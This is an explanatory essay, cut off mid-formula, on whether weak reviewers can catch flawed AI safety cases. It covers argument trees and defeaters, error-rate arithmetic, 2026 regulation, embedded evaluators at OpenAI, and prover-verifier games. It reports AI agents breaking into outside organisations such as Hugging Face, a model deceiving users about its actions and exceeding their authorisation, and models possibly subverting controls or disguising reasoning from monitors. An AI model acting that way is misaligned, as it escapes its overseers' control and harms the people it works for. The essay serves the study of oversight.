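# Can reviewers with limited expertise reject persuasive but flawed AI safety cases?

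## What a safety case is and what it means to reject a flawed one

A safety case is an argument, set out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The people who build the system usually write the case. A reviewer outside the writing team then judges it, and a board or a regulator decides whether the system may go ahead. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and British offshore oil and railways followed after disasters of their own (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). The idea was that the regulator would set the safety goal, and the company, which knows its own plant best, would work out how to meet it and explain why it had succeeded.

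Since 2024 the method has spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research topic, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. As in older industries, the reviewer knows less about the system than the people who wrote the safety case, and a document that skilled people wrote to show that their product is safe will tend to read well even if it isn't. The long history of safety cases doesn't settle whether reviewers can overcome this difficulty, because industries have adopted the method on its face validity, as Habli and colleagues put it, without conclusive evidence that it works.

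### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims which, if true, together imply that the system meets the objectives. The evidence supports the lowest-level claims, and consists of material such as test results, expert consultations and reports from outsiders the developer hired to attack the system. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, for example that users reach the model only through the developer's servers and that the model's abilities have not grown past a stated margin since the tests.

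Buhl and colleagues also say that the reviewer should assume a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Rejecting a case therefore means finding that it fails to show the system is safe, even though the system may be safe.

A common notation for the reasoning is claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), which breaks the case into a tree. In CAE, an "argument" is a single step of reasoning that links one level of the tree to the next, a narrower sense than in the four-part list. The small tree below is a shortened version of one in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). It is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it lacks the capability needed to cause the harm.

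```
TOP CLAIM  Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
|
|   argument: split the risk into attack scenarios, clear each one
|
+-- CLAIM 1  The system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the
|   |        level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and
|   |        exploiting vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure.
|   |
|   |   argument: let test tasks stand in for the real work
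|   |
|   +-- CLAIM 1.1  The system scores below the apprentice
|   |              threshold on the test tasks.
|   |              evidence: evaluation report
|   |
|   +-- CLAIM 1.2  The tasks and the threshold are good
|   |              stand-ins for the real work.
|   |              evidence: trials with people, expert opinion
|   |
|   +-- CLAIM 1.3  The testers drew out all the ability
|                  that the system has.
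|                  evidence: testing log, independent review
|
+-- CLAIM 2  The scenarios examined include every easy route
             to serious harm.
             evidence: risk analysis, checked by outsiders
```

The test tasks that Goemans and colleagues have in mind are capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target system. A computer can score them. To decide which score would amount to real help, the testers need to know how far a novice and an apprentice would get with only internet search.

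A defeater is a specific reason to doubt any part of such a tree. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim directly, for example with a record of a novice breaking into a replica of a power station's network with the system's help. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example by pointing out that half the test runs crashed and were counted as failures. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The scores may be accurate, for example, but the puzzles may resemble real infrastructure so little that a low score is weak grounds for Claim 1.

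A case can also be flawed without any single defeater that refutes it, because small doubts about each step can add up to serious doubt about the top claim. Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the whole, they needed about 99.3% in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is 0.952). This result assumes that the components are independent and that no second line of argument backs up the first.

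### Five kinds of flaw, and which ones a reader can see

Without Claim 1.2, the inference is invalid. Poor scores on puzzles do not imply inability at real attacks unless something connects the two, and a reader who knows nothing about hacking can notice that the connection is missing. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about the original template, in which Goemans and colleagues support the claim that the system "poses no risk" of novel kinds of cyberattack directly with evidence, without an argument connecting them. The evidence consists of plans to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the system offline in an emergency. These plans could limit the damage from a novel attack, but they do not show that there is no risk, and Goemans and colleagues themselves list the possibility that harm happens too fast for the monitoring to catch it.

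The same kind of gap appears in older industries. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two members of their team read three published safety cases, two on European air traffic and one on nuclear waste. One air traffic argument based the safety of the whole airspace on the safety of each region, but omitted what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Both readers caught this gap.

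A shift in a term's meaning is also visible in the text, but it is harder to catch. The checklist for developers by Barrett and colleagues includes a case where "uplift", the help a system gives an attacker, has a stricter meaning high in the tree than in the claims below. The tree above makes this mistake easy. Claim 1 is about skill, specifically whether a novice can do an apprentice's work, while the top claim is about risk, which also rises if an attacker of unchanged skill can launch a hundred times as many attacks. A developer who writes "no uplift" at both levels is using the term in two different senses. Two careful readers may disagree about where such shifts occur. In the first air traffic case, Greenwell and colleagues used two readers, who each marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading but had none in common.

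A reader can see that the test conditions differ from the scope of the safety case, but not whether the difference stops the evidence from carrying over to deployment. For AI, it often does. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's behaviour varies with the prompt, that its risks change when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and that the supplier may update it without telling the organisation that relies on it. People also discover capabilities after release that nobody had tested for. In the cyber example, a hostile state might train the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities that the testers never had. The evaluation report could then be accurate but describe a weaker system than the one the attacker uses.

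When a safety case omits a hazard, nothing in its text shows the omission. The template by Goemans and colleagues covers AI that assists human attackers and leaves AI that attacks on its own initiative to future research, because they considered that hazard speculative in 2024. They state this limit openly, which is fine in a template, but a developer who copied the structure and presented it as covering all cyber risk would be making a false Claim 2. To notice this, a reviewer would need a list of hazards from another source. Even a specialist's list may be incomplete, because governments keep some attack methods secret.

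Withheld evidence is even harder for a reader to detect. Suppose the developer ran two sets of test tasks, the system did well on one, and the developer reported only the other. The report can be identical to one that an honest developer would have written after running only that set, so close reading can't distinguish them. To find the omission, the reviewer would need the right to see internal records, question staff, or rerun the tests. Outsiders seldom have such rights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party assessments rest on public information and public products, and that where outsiders do see private material, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

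### What "limited expertise" covers

A reviewer can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence or training. Buhl and colleagues say that a body reviewing AI safety cases would ideally have expertise in frontier AI and risk assessment, the capacity to review in depth, powers to gather information, and access to the model. If we add tools to that list, a reviewer can be short of four separate things: expertise, capacity, access to information and the model, and tools.

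Subject knowledge matters most for spotting missing hazards and evidence that may not carry over. It matters much less for checking logic. Greenwell and colleagues chose their three cases partly because people without expert knowledge of air traffic or nuclear waste could analyse them, and their two readers found 29 distinct faults in the first case alone. The readers were judging the form of the argument, not whether the airspace was safe. Reviewers also need more than one kind of knowledge. For teams reviewing AI cases, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) mentions experience in safety engineering from other industries, in AI risk modelling and in running evaluations, and few people have all three.

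Reviewers may also lack time. Safety cases can be long, and a term may change meaning between two uses eighty pages apart. To keep their study manageable, Greenwell and colleagues read only the diagrams of the two air traffic cases, nine pages of one and two pages of the other. A regulator who is responsible for the whole document cannot narrow the review that way, even with a launch date approaching.

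Reviewers need access to discover withheld evidence, and an expert without access is in nearly the same position as a layman. But access trades off against independence. Buhl and colleagues observe that an outside ethics board has less time and less hands-on experience with the models than the developer's own safety team, which is the group least able to judge independently.

Tools are anything that lets a reviewer get further with the same knowledge, time and access, such as a checklist, software that traces every use of a term, or a second AI model set to look for defeaters. One example is the taxonomy by Greenwell and colleagues, which lists 33 fallacies in eight groups for safety professionals with no training in logic. A tool may make up for a lack of time or logical training, but it is much less clear how any checklist could make up for evidence the reviewer has never seen.

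### Persuasive, sound and honest

The British defence definition that Feakins and colleagues quote asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case. Two of those adjectives describe an effect on the reader and only the last describes the reasoning, and nothing guarantees that they go together. A case is persuasive to the extent that reviewers are inclined to accept it. It is sound, in the sense Barrett and colleagues use, if every deductive step is valid and every step from evidence to claim passes a threshold of credibility set beforehand. (Theorists of proof use "soundness" for a property of the checking procedure, which is a different thing.)

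Clear definitions and an explicit argument tree make a sound safety case easier to accept, but they also make a flawed one look sound. Length can hide flaws too. The taxonomy of Greenwell and colleagues includes "diversionary arguments", in which a mass of irrelevant material draws attention away from a weakly supported claim. Both of their readers judged the nuclear waste case the most compelling of the three they read. One found no faults in it. The other found three but later agreed that one was valid reasoning, so reviewers can raise false alarms as well as miss flaws.

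How the flaw got there matters too. A developer might choose test tasks that are too hard, so that the system fails them and looks harmless. The developer may have honestly misjudged the difficulty, or may have been influenced by confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Barrett and colleagues expect this bias in safety cases because the people writing them are reasoning towards a conclusion they already want, and give the choice of unrevealing test tasks as their example. The developer may also have picked the tasks in order to deceive. Goemans and colleagues list commercial pressure to choose tasks that the system does badly on as a defeater of their own template.

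Honest mistakes, bias and deception look alike on paper but behave differently under review. An honest author who learns of a mistake will fix it, and honest mistakes fall more or less anywhere in the document, including where the reviewer is strong. Bias is more systematic. To counter it, Barrett and colleagues propose appointing challengers to look for flaws, much as a prosecutor offsets a defence lawyer. Without that opposition, a review can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", an exercise in confirming the case that ends in automatic approval. Deception is the hardest to deal with, because a deceiver can put the flaw where this particular reviewer is weakest. The older tools were not built to handle deception. Greenwell and colleagues removed every fallacy of wilful deception from their list because they assumed that safety arguments contain none.

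### Two ways to be wrong, and what approval is worth

The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed cases that reviewers accept, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound cases that they reject. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who rejects every case never accepts a flawed one but is useless for telling flawed cases from sound ones.

How far to trust an approval depends on both error rates and on the share of submitted cases that are flawed. Suppose reviewers accept 30% of flawed cases (the false acceptance rate) and reject 10% of sound ones (the false rejection rate). If 2,000 of 10,000 cases are flawed, the reviewers accept 600 flawed cases and 7,200 sound ones, so 7.7% of the accepted cases are flawed. If half of the 10,000 were flawed, 25% of the accepted cases would be flawed.

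If developers can resubmit a rejected case unchanged for up to three reviews in total, and each review is independent, the chance that all three reject a flawed case is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. About 66% of flawed cases would therefore pass.

| Submissions allowed in total | Flawed cases accepted (of 2,000) | Sound cases accepted (of 8,000) | Flawed share of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 7,200 | 7.7% |
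| 2 | 1,020 | 7,920 | 11.4% |
| 3 | 1,314 | 7,992 | 14.1% |
| 4 | 1,520 | 7,999 | 16.0% |

With unlimited attempts, the share rises to 20%, which is the proportion of submitted cases that are flawed, so the review filters out nothing.

All of these inputs are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured such rates for AI safety cases, and only a handful of companies can write one. The least realistic assumption is independence, because reviews of the same case share a document, often a reviewer, and usually the same gaps in access. If the 30% of flawed cases that passed the first time did so because the decisive evidence was withheld, and reviewers always catch the other 70%, then resubmission lets in no additional flawed cases. The flawed share after three submissions would be about 7.0%, slightly lower than after one, because more of the sound cases pass.

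A rejection normally comes with reasons, from which the developer learns what the reviewer noticed. An honest developer uses them to repair the case, which is then no longer flawed. Another developer might use them to rewrite the passage that revealed the flaw, while leaving the flaw in place. If such rewriting cut the chance of rejection from 70% on the first attempt to 50% on the second and 30% on the third, nearly 90% of flawed cases would be approved within three attempts, and 18.3% of approvals would be wrong.

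Adding a second reviewer raises the same problem, since two people who discuss a case before forming a view may add little more than one would. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* therefore recommends that team members do their first reading separately. Separate readings can differ a good deal. In the air traffic case with 29 faults, Greenwell and colleagues' two readers flagged 15 and 18, with only four in common. Part of that gap comes from how they marked repeated faults, because one reader stopped marking a bad inference that kept recurring and the other marked it every time. But the faults that only one of them noticed were of several kinds, and either reader alone would have missed some of them.

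## How AI safety cases are reviewed today

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires a developer to get outside approval of a safety case before releasing a model. Developers hand over documents that serve some of the same purposes as a safety case, and a few reviewers can act against a model after its release. The table includes two California bills and the reviews companies have arranged themselves.

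| Arrangement | Must the developer hand over a safety argument? | Who reads it? | What may they see and test? | Can they reject it with effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if it signed the Code: a model report | The Commission's AI Office | Documents on request; the office can test the model itself | No approval step, but it can fine, restrict or recall |
| California SB 53 | No, only a published framework and summaries | The public and a state emergency office | What the developer writes | No; the attorney general can sue over violations |
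| California SB 813 (2025 text) | Only if it wants a certificate | A private body that the state designates | What certification requires | Yes, by refusing the certificate |
| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | No | Auditors on a state register | Nothing new | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | The auditor | No required audit before 2028 | No audit result before 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No, only published safety protocols | The public and a state office | Mainly what the developer writes | No veto; the state can seek fines |
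| UK AI Security Institute | No | Institute staff | What the developer agrees to share | No |
| US CAISI | No | CAISI staff | What the developer agrees to share | Not by itself |
| White House accord | No | Company staff, an outside auditor, a board committee | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Yes, under its own policy | OpenAI's own reviewers | Internal material | Yes, if OpenAI's leaders act on it |
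| Evaluators placed inside OpenAI | Evidence on agreed topics | Four outside organisations | Selected models, data and staff | Mainly by publishing what they find |

### The European Union

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, such as loss of control, cyber offence and biological incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that providers can sign to show that they comply, sets out the details. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter send the AI Office a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold.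 It therefore contains most of what a safety case does, though the provider doesn't have to lay out the reasoning as a tree.

The Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out. The Code commits signatories to independent outside evaluation unless the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or the signatory looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception may be important because the field consists of only a few dozen organisations.

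The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run evaluations, order corrections and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). A recall does enforce a rejection, but the Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model report, so a developer can release the model while officials are still reading the report.

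The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

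Over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The EU AI Office later wrote to both developers, among other recipients, after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The reviewer therefore rejected the developers' accounts of themselves, and the immediate consequence was more questions.

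The AI Office may have little power to compel answers to those questions. Mätzler reports that the office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, under the Act's rules for AI systems, a provider may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. If a provider of a general-purpose model gives too little information, the office can evaluate the model itself. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents.

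### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The law doesn't give the public or the Office access to the models, or require either to decide whether the developers' reasoning is sound. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law is therefore better at deterring lies about the evidence than at catching honest mistakes in the argument.

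A developer can write one document for several regimes. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to provide the framework that California requires and to meet its commitments under the EU Code.

California also sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can cost a developer a lot, but it comes after the incidents.

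New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows the Californian model. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office with permanent staff might in time learn to assess safety cases well, but the Act doesn't let it block a release.

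Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, because a developer that releases a model every few months will release several between audits.

Two California bills deal with reviewers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let private bodies designated by the attorney general certify models, and would give developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would create a public register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. Neither version would require developers to submit a safety case.

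### Government testers and the White House accord

The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory power to demand a model or stop a release, and it tests what developers agree to share. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also relies on voluntary agreements. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. She objects that CAISI concentrates on national security and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is an odd role for an independent evaluator.

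In June 2026 the US administration nevertheless held models back. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer who says he is not speaking for OpenAI, argues that an executive order on voluntary testing worked in practice as a licensing regime. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The essay contends that nobody knew what a developer had to show to get permission. Senior officials had fired CAISI's new head within days of his appointment, and the rest of its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period.

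This account comes from a critic and covers a few weeks, and the restrictions did not last in that form. It still illustrates what happens when officials can veto a system but have no standard to apply. If they refuse everything, a developer gains nothing by writing a sound safety case.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. According to the National Law Review, it has four layers. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It also lacks most of what would make the outside audit a real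 review, including auditor qualifications, independence rules, test methods and a requirement to publish the results. Only the directors have obvious authority to stop a release, and the accord does not specify what they must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

AI companies may set standards later. According to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

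### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The laws above mostly take effect at or after release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation earlier, before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI writes that this documentation would ideally be a full safety case, but calls that "an aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

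The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. They should hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that it does not learn to disguise its thinking. They should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them and use a live monitor that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

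A reviewer could check each of these measures without much expertise. It is harder to judge whether together they make the run safe enough, and a list of safeguards does not include an argument that they do. The missing Claim 1.2 in the cyber example is a similar gap.

OpenAI had begun using safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These insiders have access that no regulator has, and internal objections can affect decisions. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was sometimes deceptive about its actions and went beyond what users had authorised. But the company writes the safety case, picks most of its readers and bears the cost of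 a delay.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders later proposed extending the idea across the industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The leaders left open who would enforce this and what role governments would play. They favour basing the thresholds on a measure derived from perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI calculated its published perplexity figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. If the thresholds relied on such figures, reviewers would depend on the developer to learn whether a safety case was due.

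### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to work within Anthropic and have access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would also let outside evaluators work within the company. These arrangements could give reviewers the access they need to find withheld evidence.

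OpenAI had already tried a small external review of its system for monitoring agents. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risk of humans losing control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine the system. The two saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff, but they worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

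OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part looks most like the review of a safety case. Six of its staff will spend four months on the question of whether models try to subvert the controls on them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They will test four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

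- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it in internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities there. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

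The terms are better than they were in the summer, at least for Apollo. OpenAI may still ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens the published evidence. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers of the final report will therefore have some idea of what is missing, unlike readers of an ordinary safety case.

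Apollo's access is still much more limited than an employee's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said these conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

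CNA's report notes developers' worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, which gives developers a reason to be careful. But if the developer picks the staff, the models and the period under review, it also has considerable control over which flaws the reviewer can find.

### Time, money and independence

Outside evaluators rarely get enough time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release. It narrowed its work to fit, then received four days, NPR reports. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. They accept such terms because the companies "have all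 the bargaining power", said Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the law to mandate outside evaluation.

Expertise is scarce for a related reason. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, for pay that universities can't match. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government. He told NPR that people with the right knowledge will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A panel that excluded everyone with such ties would be more independent but would very likely miss more flaws.

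METR's disclosures show that a reviewer can have several kinds of tie to AI companies without being paid a fee. METR takes no ordinary payment from them, but it uses their products for free and says that this, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. Accenture has a commercial tie to Anthropic, because another part of the firm promotes the use of Anthropic's products by businesses. The two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention this. Goodfire had reportedly turned down an offer to join OpenAI, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

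All of this gives evaluators reasons to avoid a confrontation, though it doesn't prove that any evaluator softened a finding. METR's readers can take those reasons into account because METR disclosed them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

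Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and could not get the IT department to remove, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

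OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that each of them had broken the rules more than once and that the misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

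OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders have little evidence to check either account against. The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but six weeks later METR was among the four assessors. They also worried that colleagues would become afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

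### The dispute over private verifiers

If governments lack the expertise to review safety cases and companies shouldn't choose their own reviewers, governments could license private ones. Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, proposes that the government set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license "independent verification organisations" to certify developers against them. Developers who opted in would receive partial protection from liability. A verifier could lose its licence if developers it had certified failed to meet the standards. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023, in which the private regulator could also impose meaningful penalties on a developer.

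Freedman argues that the scheme separates technical findings from political decisions. It would also spare officials from having to understand each new model. They would only need to judge whether the verifiers were doing their job, and the verifiers would have to compete to find better ways of measuring safety.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects government-certified verifiers to compete on leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an analyst refused the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies were also government-certified, but this did little good, because a strict agency lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl expects verifiers to meet the government's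 minimum as quickly and cheaply as they can. He also doubts that customers would correct this, since some AI buyers would like a lenient verifier and buyers don't bear the full cost of a disaster.

The earlier resubmission calculation supports Scholl, because a developer that can try three verifiers gets three chances to have a flawed case accepted. Its assumption that reviews are independent is also more realistic for rival firms with different staff and methods, although they may all lack the same evidence. The calculation omits Scholl's biggest worry, that a firm that approves a case also gets the next customer.

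The obvious remedy is to assign verifiers at random. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation under Fathom's plan. It would, but that loss seems acceptable, because a government could fund research on better tests separately, whereas a verifier that depends on the developer's goodwill is compromised from the start. Letting verifiers fine developers, as Hadfield and Clark propose, would help less. Developers could still switch verifiers, as they could under Fathom's plan, so a verifier may be unwilling to fine them.

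The threat to withdraw a licence is harder to make effective because it works only if someone discovers that a verifier approved a flawed case. Bad loans eventually default, but a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe will usually cause none, so a verifier that wrongly approved it will look as reliable as one that was right. The government would have to test verifiers directly, for example by sending them cases it knows are flawed.

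## What theory says about a weak checker facing a stronger arguer

None of the outside reviewers described so far could build a frontier model, and most know less about a given model than its developer does. Their approval could still be useful, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying.

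Computer scientists study this situation as an interactive proof. The prover is powerful but untrusted, and the verifier is trustworthy but can do only a limited amount of computing. They exchange messages, and then the verifier answers a yes-or-no question. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, call a verifier complete if some prover can always convince it of a "yes" that is right, and sound if no prover can trick it into a "yes" that is wrong. Many protocols rely on random checks, so the standard definition, which appears in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), allows a small probability of error:

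```
Completeness   if the right answer to x is "yes", the honest prover
               gets a "yes" with probability at least 1 − ε_c

Soundness      if the right answer to x is "no", every prover
               gets a "no" with probability at least 1 − ε_s
```

Soundness has to hold against every prover, including one that has studied the verifier, while completeness needs only one good prover. Soundness is therefore a stricter requirement than a low false acceptance rate on ordinary flawed cases. If reviewers accept 30% of a batch of such cases, the soundness error ε_s is at least 30%, and it may be close to 100%, because someone who knows the reviewers' habits could write a more deceptive case than any in the batch.

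### The prover-verifier game

In a classical interactive proof, a mathematician designs the verifier. Anil and colleagues wanted a verifier that learns how to check, so they trained two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, against each other. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there.

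*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the game to language models that solve school mathematics problems. The prover writes a solution to a problem x, and the verifier gives it a score v between 0 and 1. The function "correct" equals 1 if the final answer matches the known right answer and 0 otherwise. The prover plays a helpful role, h, half the time and a sneaky role, s, the other half.

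```
Verifier's loss  =  ½ · average of L( v(x, h(x)),  correct(x, h(x)) )
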